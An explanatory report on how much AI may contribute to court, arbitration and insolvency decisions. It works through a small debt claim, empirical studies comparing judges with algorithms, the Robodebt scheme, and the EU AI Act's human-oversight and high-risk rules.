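# Keeping humans as the final decision-makers when AI is used in court, arbitration and insolvency

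## Who decides in court, arbitration and insolvency, and what AI can contribute

Courts, arbitrators and insolvency practitioners (the licensed people who take charge when a business or a person cannot pay its debts) make decisions that bind others, often about money. Many of them now use artificial intelligence to search files and case law, summarize long documents, compare one side's account with the other's, and write text that a judge or clerk would once have written. Most rules on this use of AI still require a person to make the decision. That person, called the final decision-maker, has the legal authority to decide and answers for the result and the reasons for it.

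How much this requirement achieves depends on what a legal decision consists of and how much of it the software has done before the person looks at the case.

### The parts of a legal decision

Suppose a joiner fits shelves in a shop for 3,000 euros. The shopkeeper pays 1,000 and withholds the rest because two of the shelves sagged seven days after the joiner finished. The contract requires the customer to report defects in writing within seven days, and a customer who reports late loses the right to deduct anything. The shopkeeper sent a text message about the shelves on the ninth day. Another tradesman has offered to repair them for 600 euros. The joiner thinks the shopkeeper overloaded the shelves with tins of paint, and sues for the outstanding 2,000.

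Someone first has to find the facts, such as whether the shelves sagged because of bad fitting or because of the paint. The evidence is a few photographs, the repair quotation, and two people who each have a reason to remember events in their own favour. Someone then has to interpret the law, which here includes the contract. The message came too late if the seven days run from the end of the work, but in time if they run from the day the defect appeared.

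The judge then applies the law to the facts. If the fitting was poor and the message was in time, the shopkeeper may deduct the cost of the repair and owes 1,400 euros. Otherwise the shopkeeper owes 2,000 euros. The judge may also have some discretion, which is a choice the law leaves open within limits, for example over payment by instalments or who bears the costs. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and a higher court can check the reasoning.

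In practice, these parts depend on each other. How a judge reads the clause determines which facts matter. If the judge counts the seven days from the end of the work, there is no need to ask why the shelves sagged, because the answer would not change the outcome. This makes it hard to hand one part of a decision to software without affecting the others.

### Who holds the decision

In court, the judge decides, using power that comes from the state. In Germany, for example, Article 92 of the constitution entrusts judicial power to the courts. A research project at the University of Münster starts from that article and examines how transparent an AI recommendation must be for the decision to remain the judge's own. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, Germany's justice ministry holds that a human must make the final decision in a dispute and take personal responsibility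 for it.

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement rather than from public office. The parties agree, usually in a clause of their contract, that a private person will decide any dispute between them. Courts generally enforce the arbitrator's award and seldom reopen its merits. If the joiner's contract had contained an arbitration clause, an arbitrator rather than a judge would interpret the seven-day rule, and the loser would have little chance of getting that interpretation reviewed.

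Suppose instead that the shop becomes insolvent before the trial. An insolvency practitioner (a liquidator, an administrator or a trustee, depending on the procedure) takes over its affairs, and the joiner becomes one creditor among many. Typically, the practitioner first decides whether to accept the joiner's claim and for how much, the creditors vote on certain proposals, and the court hears challenges and gives the approvals that the law reserves to it. Because the final decision-maker changes from one step to the next, AI advice to the practitioner may reach the creditors as the practitioner's own view.

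### Seven levels of AI contribution

Several scales of automation already exist. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?*, part of an inquiry into AI in the courts and tribunals of Victoria, Australia, sets out five steps: a system can present information, filter it, guide a person through the decision, recommend a course of action, or make the final decision. The law article abstracted in beSpacific's *AI Jurisprudence* uses a coarser scale of AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges. The scale in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) is also coarser, ranging from digital tools without algorithmic processing, through recommendations on outcomes, to autonomous online courts.

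AI can contribute to a legal decision at seven levels. It can retrieve material, summarise it, raise questions, present options, recommend one outcome, draft the decision, or decide. The distinctions matter most in the upper half, because a list of options, a recommendation and a finished draft leave a person with quite different work.

Most reported use of generative AI in European courts is for basic support tasks. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), include a survey from October 2025. Of 33 respondents, 46% confirmed that their courts use generative AI. They mostly named summarising and editorial help, and nobody named the numerical estimation of outcomes.

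CEPEJ also keeps a register of AI systems in justice, generative or otherwise. *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a Greek Ministry of Justice list drawn from the register as it stood on 19 February 2026, has 37 systems for document search and review, 43 for sorting and allocating cases, 70 for "decision support" and only 4 for predicting the outcome of litigation. The 70 are hard to classify because "decision support" could mean anything from preparing a chronology to recommending a result.

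Courts might go further with AI in cases like the joiner's claim. CEPEJ suggests pilot projects in payment-order procedures, claims for fixed amounts and small trials, provided all the evidence is in documents.

At the lowest level, the system retrieves the contract, the invoice, the text message and the photographs from the file, and perhaps some earlier judgments on clauses that set a deadline for complaints. The judge still reads everything it finds and does all five parts of the decision, but will probably never see what the search leaves out. The Victorian commission's example of roadside cameras in New South Wales shows the same effect in a simpler form. AI picks out images that may show a driver using a phone, and an officer reviews them before deciding on a penalty. The officer can correct a wrong accusation but has no chance to catch an offence the AI missed.

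AI legal search tools can also invent material. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* cites rates of false output between 17 and 33 per cent for products made specially for lawyers. These early figures are a poor guide to current products, but a judge would still have to check the cited cases.

A summary saves the judge more reading but leaves more of the decision to the AI. For example, a one-page chronology might record that the shopkeeper "complained on day nine, two days after the deadline". Each date is correct, but calling the complaint late already settles when the seven days begin. A better summary would give only the dates of the end of the work, the sagging and the message. At this level, the judge still has to make the whole decision and also has to compare the summary with the documents, a comparison CEPEJ expressly asks for.

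The system can also list questions for the judge. CEPEJ describes software that identifies the disputed issues by comparing the claim with the defence. Here the list might include which day the seven days run from and whether any photograph shows what was on the shelves. The judge has to answer these questions and think of any that the list omits.

Such questions may be most useful when nobody defends the claim. If the shopkeeper never responds, the court can give a judgment based on that silence, called a default judgment, and no opponent will point out a gap in the joiner's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which grew out of a collaboration with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, is about using AI to help the people who review these cases. In the joiner's case, a useful question would be whether the claim ever reached the shopkeeper.

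When the system presents options, it gives the judge an option set of two or more possible outcomes, with the grounds or consequences of each. One option would be 2,000 euros, on the ground that the paint caused the damage or that the message came too late. The other would be 1,400 euros, on the ground that the fitting was poor and the message was in time. To choose, the judge must settle the facts and the reading of the clause. A less obvious task is to notice a missing option. A judge who thinks the fitting and the paint both played a part, and would deduct 300 euros, will not find that outcome on the list.

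When AI recommends a single answer, say 1,400 euros, the judge no longer sees the alternatives and is left to agree with it or find grounds to depart from it. The recommendation may rest on legal argument or only on a forecast of what courts usually do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish forecasting a decision from making one, using the risk scores that criminal courts consult on bail, sentencing and parole.

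The machine's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded data, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), which also depends on things the record does not contain (U, such as signs of remorse) and on noise (ε, such as tiredness). The decision, D, is a further step because the judge may also weigh deterrence or retribution, neither of which is a prediction about the defendant.

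The distinction also applies to the debt claim, although the model was built for another purpose. A system trained on old judgments might correctly forecast that a court would award the joiner 1,400 euros. But the forecast alone would not provide an interpretation of the seven-day clause, which the judge needs in order to explain the decision to the losing side.

At the next level the system drafts the decision: findings, reading of the clause, amount and reasons, ready for signature. In law the judge still has everything to do. In practice what remains is to check a text that already hangs together, and a coherent text gives a reader few places to start doubting it. (A system could also write one draft for each possible outcome, which would turn the drafts into an option set.)

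Some working AI systems already draft decisions. According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), AI in Chinese courts prepares draft decisions for simple cases but remains an assistant to the judge. The evidence for arbitration is thinner. techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, a repost of a press report, describes an American Arbitration Association system for disputes that rest on documents alone. The system takes the parties through their dispute and drafts a decision on who should win and why.

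CEPEJ would allow AI to propose drafts in highly standardised procedures, provided earlier phases have gone well and a person approves every output, but it also says that courts should not delegate legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. A draft judgment for the joiner would contain a version of both. Whether the court has delegated them depends on what the judge does with the draft.

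At the top of the scale, the system decides the case and issues an order for 2,000 euros without anyone looking at the file. A right of appeal would bring in a human judge afterwards, but only if the shopkeeper learns of it in time and thinks the disputed 600 euros are worth the trouble. In 2019 the press reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but the Estonian government has since stated publicly that it is not developing one.

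### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The work assigned to a person on paper may differ from the work the person does, and four terms describe how. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or draft on a later judgment, so a judge who has seen "1,400" may still end up close to it after finding a fault in the reasoning. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output on a question that the person would have answered correctly alone. Deskilling is the loss of professional skill through lack of practice, which becomes apparent over years, while the other three can appear in a single case.

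All of this can happen without the software recommending an outcome. CEPEJ warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a system's speed and apparent accuracy trusts its summaries and case-law reports too much and stops consulting the originals. That can happen at the second of the seven levels, where the software proposes no outcome.

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for keeping a person involved, and it can describe every level except the one where the system decides. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) defines it fairly precisely as a judge reviewing each output of a decision-support system and choosing whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. This definition fits a recommendation or a draft well, but it fits a search result less well because there is no outcome to defer to. The press report on the American Arbitration Association uses the same phrase for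 a system that writes the whole decision.

So we learn from the phrase that a person was present, but very little about what that person did. It would apply both to a judge who spent a morning on the joiner's contract and the photographs and to one who signed a finished draft after reading it for two minutes.

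## Why full automation is rejected, and the case for it

If a judge's part in a case can shrink to two minutes of reading and a signature, it is fair to ask why a judge is needed. A program could send the joiner and the shopkeeper an order for 1,400 or 2,000 euros on the day the last document came in. Opponents of full automation usually make several arguments at once. Some are about how well the software does the job and would weaken with a better model, while others would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

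### Slow courts and inconsistent judges

The case for automation starts with court delays. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, opposes replacing judges. But it treats a hearing without unreasonable delay as part of the right to a fair trial, and cites a backlog of more than 80 million cases in Brazil. At Brazil's Supreme Court, a system called VICTOR takes a couple of seconds to do an admissibility check that takes a person 44 minutes on average.

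Cost matters most when the sum is small. The joiner and the shopkeeper have a real dispute over 600 euros, but either may drop a good argument because pursuing it costs more than that. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave as Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), Vos (2026) expects many litigants to prefer an automated decision in minutes, at little or no cost, to a human one after months or years. He points out that people already accept something similar from eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them with no human involved.

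Another complaint is that the result depends on which judge hears the case. Giving several judges the same file would test this, but *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that recruiting judges for such an experiment has proved impractical, and builds statistical models of individual judges instead. A study of bail in Texas uses a similar method, and its results are relevant to both sides of the argument.

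### Bail decisions that small decision trees reproduce

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston. After a hearing, the magistrate either favours release on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or sets a cash amount. For each magistrate, the researchers fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge. Trees at most five questions deep reproduced between 75 and 100 per cent of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21.

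This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers first removed the cases that none of their best trees could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. A tree that matches 90 per cent of the remaining decisions matches only about 74 per cent of the original ones. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases, so a rule that always refused one would do better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that when one outcome is rare, a model can score well by never predicting it. To guard against this, the researchers who built the trees also report a score that gives both outcomes equal weight. The tree for one magistrate still reached 93 per cent on that score, so the regularity is real, at least in the cases they kept.

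The cases they removed may matter more to the question of replacing magistrates. The researchers read 100 of them and traced every one to a mistake on a form, to events outside the county, or to details the magistrate knew and the database lacked. One defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two other cases the database recorded the same kind of family assault, but the magistrate thought one was much more serious and refused a personal bond only in that case. A program that worked from the recorded data would have treated the two alike. Better records would fix some of this, but a person would still have to notice relevant facts that the form didn't ask for.

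Magistrates also disagree with each other, so the designers of an automated system would have to choose which one to copy. In similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier rulings 76 per cent of the time and with each other's only about 55 per cent. The decision trees fitted to Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Whether the defendant was African American ranked among the fifteen most useful variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This does not prove that those magistrates weighed race, which may stand in for something else, but a program trained to imitate them would reproduce the pattern either way.

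Predictability does not show that a magistrate is replaceable. A magistrate can be consistently wrong, and a decision tree that reproduces a magistrate's habits does not justify them. Manchanda and colleagues themselves reject replacement, because people must be able to turn to someone when the algorithm or its data is wrong. Their study does support the complaint about inconsistency. A defendant's freedom should not depend on which magistrate is on duty. A single program would end that problem, and a common guideline for magistrates, which the researchers also suggest, would largely end it too.

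### Language models and judges on the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the earlier experiment had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

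In a later test, judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says that the judges' answers varied and sometimes contained errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still doubts that models will replace judges, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench.

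Judges are not obviously better than the model on this question. Experienced judges may bend a rule because they see that it would work badly in the case at hand, which would mean the model lacks a skill. But they may also bend it because they like the defendant, in which case an unlikeable defendant would do better with the model. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because it has no agreed standard for how much sympathy should count.

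In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and a group of human participants 25 questions about whether conduct was reasonable, with the models' possible use as "silicon jurors" in mind. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones. Models did much worse on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), they averaged 72 per cent on factual correctness and under 40 per cent on legal reasoning, and the examiners complained that one answer looked legitimate until they read it carefully. These results are for models available in 2025 and are weak evidence of how a current model would score.

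### Predictions made from finished judgments

Supporters of automation can also cite a large literature that claims to forecast court decisions. Steffek (2024), in *A Story of Two Holy Grails*, counts more than two hundred such papers, many with scores of 80 per cent or higher. But he also reports that Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride examined over 150 papers and concluded that only about 7 per cent really predict judgments.

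In most of the papers, the researchers ask the model to guess the result from the facts in the published judgment, because they have no access to the files a party holds before trial, such as the joiner's contract, invoice, photographs and text message. A judge writes the statement of facts after forming a view of the case. A judge who has decided that the complaint came too late will probably dwell on the dates and pass quickly over the sagging shelves. The model can pick up the outcome from the selection of facts and the tone. It is then classifying a finished decision, which is much easier than forecasting one.

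Steffek is less critical of such work than Medvedeva and McBride, and accepts it as long as researchers are open about their method. In his own team's study of UK employment tribunals, human experts scored 67 per cent and the best model 56 per cent on a measure that combines how many predictions are right with how many of the actual outcomes they catch. The study dates from 2024 and used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the gap may well have closed since. He knew of no prediction study for insolvency.

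The evidence on bias is as unsettled as the evidence on accuracy. Satterthwaite cites COMPAS, an American risk score that wrongly predicted reoffending nearly twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. But Manchanda and colleagues cite a study of New York bail cases in which a simple model predicted missed court dates better than the judges did, and could have reduced both detention and racial disparities. Vos argues that it is illogical to hold software to a standard that people do not meet, and on accuracy and bias that seems right. The fair comparison is with the judges a country actually has. If a model made fewer errors than those judges on independent files, and its errors were more evenly spread, the objections about accuracy and bias would be much weaker.

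### Authority, reasons and answerability

Under the argument from authority, such a model may not decide cases even if it exists. The first premise is that only an independent and impartial tribunal established by law may impose a binding decision about someone's rights. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights uses this wording, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses nearly the same wording. The second premise is that only people can form such a tribunal.

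The second premise is the contested one, because neither article mentions humans. Satterthwaite reads the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as requiring "access to a human judge". This expert interpretation carries weight but binds no court. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues that both treaties implicitly require a human judge and that the requirement should be made explicit, which more or less concedes that the text leaves room for doubt. Vos thinks an AI can "probably never" qualify under Article 6, but notes that some people disagree.

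His second argument does not rely on the treaties. He says the right to a human decision is so deeply embedded in the constitution that only legislation could change it. This is easier to defend but gives the public less protection, because parliament could abolish human judges for small claims. A better AI model would not overcome the argument from authority, but on this version a statute might. It would then matter whether the human right under the treaties limits what the statute can do, and no court seems to have settled that.

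In a talk published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), Vos gives a practical reason for treating courts differently from government offices. A government may use AI to work out a pension, but a final judicial decision is the last chance to challenge what the government did. If AI also makes that decision, someone with an unusual case may never reach a person who can see that it is unusual.

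In arbitration the argument from authority is much weaker, because the arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties should not agree to have a machine decide their dispute. The loser might still ask a court to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, which makes the choice riskier. Insolvency differs from arbitration because most creditors never chose the practitioner and never agreed to let a program value their claims.

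The argument from reasons is that the losing side is entitled to the reasons that actually moved the decider, and that the reasons a model prints may have had nothing to do with its output. This argument is weaker than its supporters tend to admit, because the reasons human judges give may also differ from the ones that moved them. Posner makes the argument, but he also describes a gap between how judges reach their decisions and how they justify them. The bail study suggests the same gap, since a magistrate may write about the danger to a victim on the form while a decision tree that starts with the defendant's age predicts most of the results.

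If hidden motives disqualify a model, they should worry us in judges too. The remaining argument is that judges can check their stated reasons against what they really think, and sometimes find while writing that those reasons do not hold up. Nobody can yet confirm that a model does this. That could change if researchers learn to trace a model's output to its causes, so this objection falls between those that better technology can answer and those that it cannot.

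The argument from answerability is stronger. Someone must be answerable for a decision, meaning that a higher court can correct them, colleagues and the press can criticise them, and a disciplinary body can remove them for misconduct. A program cannot lose its post or its reputation. Compensation from its maker or the court service would be a poor substitute, even where the law provides for it. Vos's lecture describes a legal statement of July 2026 on when developers and users of AI are liable for harm under English law. But judges themselves are mostly immune from claims for damages, so people must expect something other than money from them. Even when the arguments are evenly balanced, Posner would rather have "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

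### Discretion and the choice of a threshold

Some decisions have no correct answer in the data. Suppose the shopkeeper asks to pay in twelve instalments, and a model trained on old cases estimates a 70 per cent chance that all twelve will arrive. Even if that estimate is accurate, the court must still decide whether 70 per cent is enough, which depends on how much hardship it is prepared to risk causing the joiner in order to spare the shopkeeper.

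Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same problem in criminal justice. A risk tool produces a probability, and someone has to decide what probability counts as "high risk". A lower threshold means detaining more people who would not have offended, while a higher one means releasing more who will. They conclude that the choice is normative rather than empirical. Past decisions show where earlier judges set the threshold, but not whether they were right.

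A defender of automation can reply that a legislature could choose the threshold once, in public, and let the machine apply it. For many routine matters this is a good reply, and it may be fairer than leaving the threshold to each judge. But a fixed rule removes the discretion and whatever it was for, such as making allowance for the shopkeeper whose child is in hospital. A related problem is that systems trained on old cases have no examples of departures that no judge has yet made, and judges from common-law countries told Satterthwaite they worried that law made by such systems might stagnate.

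### Robodebt and the repeated error

Human judges make different mistakes, while a single system repeats the same mistake whenever the facts are the same. Suppose 10,000 debt claims contain the joiner's clause, and half of all judges wrongly count the seven days from the end of the work. Some customers lose unfairly and others win, and the conflicting judgments may prompt an appeal. If one program decides all the claims and makes that error, every customer who complains more than seven days after the work ended loses, and there are no conflicting judgments to reveal the problem. Using several programs may not help much, because *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found far less disagreement between AI models, even from different families, than between people.

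Australia has already seen what automation can do, even with software much simpler than AI. From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme known as "Robodebt" recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When the two sets of figures did not match, staff had previously investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, often years later. If they could not, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

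Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight (the real rates were more complicated). She has received what she was entitled to and owes nothing.

The tax record, however, shows A$26,000 for the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight when divided by 26. The software counts this as her income during the months when she had no work. On that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and, over 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, which people who need benefits for part of the year rarely have.

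With staff no longer checking each mismatch, cases rose from around 20,000 a year to around 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, and that the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. It also said that whenever government automates a decision, it should provide a clear way to seek review, explain plainly how the process works, and publish the rules behind it so that outside experts can examine them.

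With payslips for each fortnight, the same program would have correctly calculated that the student owed nothing, but better data would not have fixed the scheme's other problems. Members of the appeals tribunal held in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department generally accepted the result for that one person and went on averaging for everybody else. A human decision at the end of the process helped those who got that far, but most people did not. People also designed the scheme, defended it and ignored the warnings. Robodebt is a strong argument for checking individual cases, but it does not support the idea that officials will behave well because they are human.

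### Consent and public acceptance

Vos has moved towards automation, though less far than some headlines suggest. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025), he withdrew an earlier claim that people would never accept machines in emotional matters, and accepted that some might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a child custody decision. Local Government Lawyer reported that in April 2026 he said "basic economics" would lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions, at first only with the parties' agreement. In Sydney he suggested this could begin with calculations such as damages for personal injury or the value of a minority shareholder's shares.

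His firm condition is that courts should impose a machine's decision only on people who have given free and fully informed consent. He also notes that most countries have neither built nor tested the specialised models such decisions would require, and he leaves open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

The prediction about public opinion seems plausible, at least for small disputes. It is less clear that consent can justify automated decisions in the way he suggests. If the choice is between a free answer today and a human judge in eighteen months, a joiner who cannot pay his suppliers may not feel that he has a choice. Satterthwaite similarly argues that a small claim for the court may be a very large one for the person, who should not have to give up a human judge because of the sum involved. Consent is also a problem in debt cases because the defendant often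 never replies, and that silence is not informed consent, even though the creditor may be happy to have a machine decide.

Estonia's justice ministry has denied developing a "robot judge", an example often cited by those who think the public has already accepted AI judges. The story began in March 2019 with a report in the magazine *Wired*, which said the judge would handle claims of up to 7,000 euros, and it spread through newspapers and law journals. The ministry did not correct the story until February 2022, in a statement headed "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", which added that the public sector had never had the ambition to build one. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps in the courts where possible, as many other countries are trying to do.

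A court could still arrive at full automation without announcing it. Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest part of the subject, because software can advise far faster than a judge can check. He warns that if a judge is given 1,000 proposed decisions, pressure of time and money will lead to approval. Satterthwaite sees a related difficulty with full checking, because a judge who repeats all of the software's work to verify it saves no time, and saving time was the reason for buying the software.

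## What legislation reserves to a human decision-maker

Vos worries about a judge who approves 1,000 proposed decisions because there is no time to check them. That judge may be acting lawfully, depending on whether the law in question regulates the software, the personal data that goes into it, or the decision itself. The European Union's AI Act regulates the software. It imposes duties, including human oversight, on those who build and use AI for courts, but it does not ban automated judgments. Outright bans come from data protection law and national statutes, and most cover less than their wording suggests.

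### A rule about software and a sentence about judges

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, but it does not ban deciding court cases by machine. The Act allows high-risk systems under conditions. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these systems include AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case.

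*Recital 61*, which people usually quote about judges, states that AI tools may support them but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital is part of the preamble, where the legislature gives its reasons. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the articles.

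Recital 61 contains the Act's strongest wording on human judges, but recitals are not binding. If the shopkeeper received an automated judgment for 2,000 euros, the recital alone would not overturn it. A lawyer could cite it to argue for a strict reading of the Act's articles on oversight, but would probably rely more on the right to a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding.

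The wording of point 8(a) is also a little awkward. It covers systems that assist a judicial authority, so on a literal reading it would not cover a program that decides cases alone. The most drastic system would then be free of duties that apply to a drafting aid. A court would be unlikely to accept that result, but the wording suggests that the legislature assumed a human judge would decide and never wrote that requirement into an article.

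### What the oversight duties require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company or body that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court or ministry that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

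Suppose the software drafts a judgment awarding the joiner 1,400 euros. The provider must give the judge a way to reject the draft and enough information to see where it might be wrong. The ministry must make sure she has the training to do so. Neither article specifies how much of the file she must read or forbids her to sign after two minutes. A court service that gave its judges no realistic time for review could hardly claim to support their oversight, but this organisational failure would not by itself invalidate a judgment.

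The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislature did not write a similar rule for draft judgments. The reason may be judicial independence, which would be in question if a product-safety law prescribed how judges read a file.

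The 2026 amendments changed neither article, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They did soften Article 4, which sets the general duty to train staff to use AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk tools.

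### The postponement to December 2027

Courts do not yet have to comply with these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new date does not depend on the standards.

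If a court starts using a drafting tool before December 2027, the duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private arbitral institution is not a public authority, so the 2030 deadline would not normally apply to its tools, and it could in principle keep an unchanged drafting tool outside the Act indefinitely.

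### Why a human signature does not take a tool out of the class

Whether a tool is high-risk at all is often the harder question. The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the consultation had closed in July and the Commission had not yet adopted the guidelines. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

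The European Commission's position is that human involvement does not take an AI system out of the high-risk class. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A judge signing off at the end does not change that purpose. Oversight is a duty that follows from being in the high-risk class. If it also exempted a system from that class, a provider could avoid the rules on effective oversight by promising minimal oversight.

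There is an exit in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
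- it performs a preparatory task.

The provider makes this assessment itself, and the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory, but adding a reviewer is not enough. For example, a tool that sorts incoming claims by type can qualify for the exemption. If it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, and this goes beyond purely technical checks, it loses the exemption even when court staff review every recommendation.

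A system that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or economic situation. A model that estimates whether the shopkeeper will pay all twelve instalments is therefore profiling, provided the shopkeeper trades as an individual and not through a company. If the court uses the model to decide on instalments, its provider could not rely on the filter by calling the model preparatory.

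The European Commission's web page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists examples for courts. Applying them to the joiner's claim gives the following results.

| What the tool does | Position in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches judgments by keyword or area of law | Outside point 8(a) | It finds sources and does not interpret them |
| Builds a chronology from the invoice, message and photographs | Outside point 8(a) | It organises evidence and draws no conclusion |
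| Sorts the claim as a contract case | Inside, but exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory |
| Corrects the style of a finished judgment | Exempt, if inside at all | It improves completed human work |
| Chooses precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It helps apply the law to the case |
| Drafts a payment order for 2,000 euros | High-risk | It comes too close to the decision |

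This scheme is hard to apply to summaries. The European Commission exempts a search engine that summarises published judgments, but says that a tool which identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk. Many products do both. A chronology that gives three dates is outside point 8(a), but adding "two days after the deadline" involves interpreting the contract, which probably brings the chronology within it. The same software might produce either version, depending on the prompt, yet the provider has to classify the software before any judge uses it.

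### Text modules and unanswered questions

Some courts face thousands of nearly identical claims, and software can suggest ready-made paragraphs for the judge's decisions. The Commission gives the example of a system that extracts the facts, groups similar cases, searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and suggests paragraphs based on how those cases ended. The extraction and grouping alone could count as preparatory, but the Commission classifies the whole system as high-risk because its combined outputs may materially influence the result. A provider cannot avoid this classification by selling the parts as separate modules that work together.

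Suppose a clause in a joiner's contract sets a seven-day limit for complaints, and earlier judgments counted the days from the end of the work. The system groups his claim with those cases and drafts a paragraph rejecting the complaint as late. The judge can delete the paragraph, but the software has already selected a reading of the clause and generated reasons for it.

Offering several paragraphs would probably not change the system's classification, because the European Commission considers that a system can help apply the law without recommending a decision. The draft gives no example of a system that offers options, but a tool that presented 1,400 and 2,000 euros with the grounds for each would fit that description well. Options may be better for the judge's thinking, but that would not in itself reduce the provider's duties.

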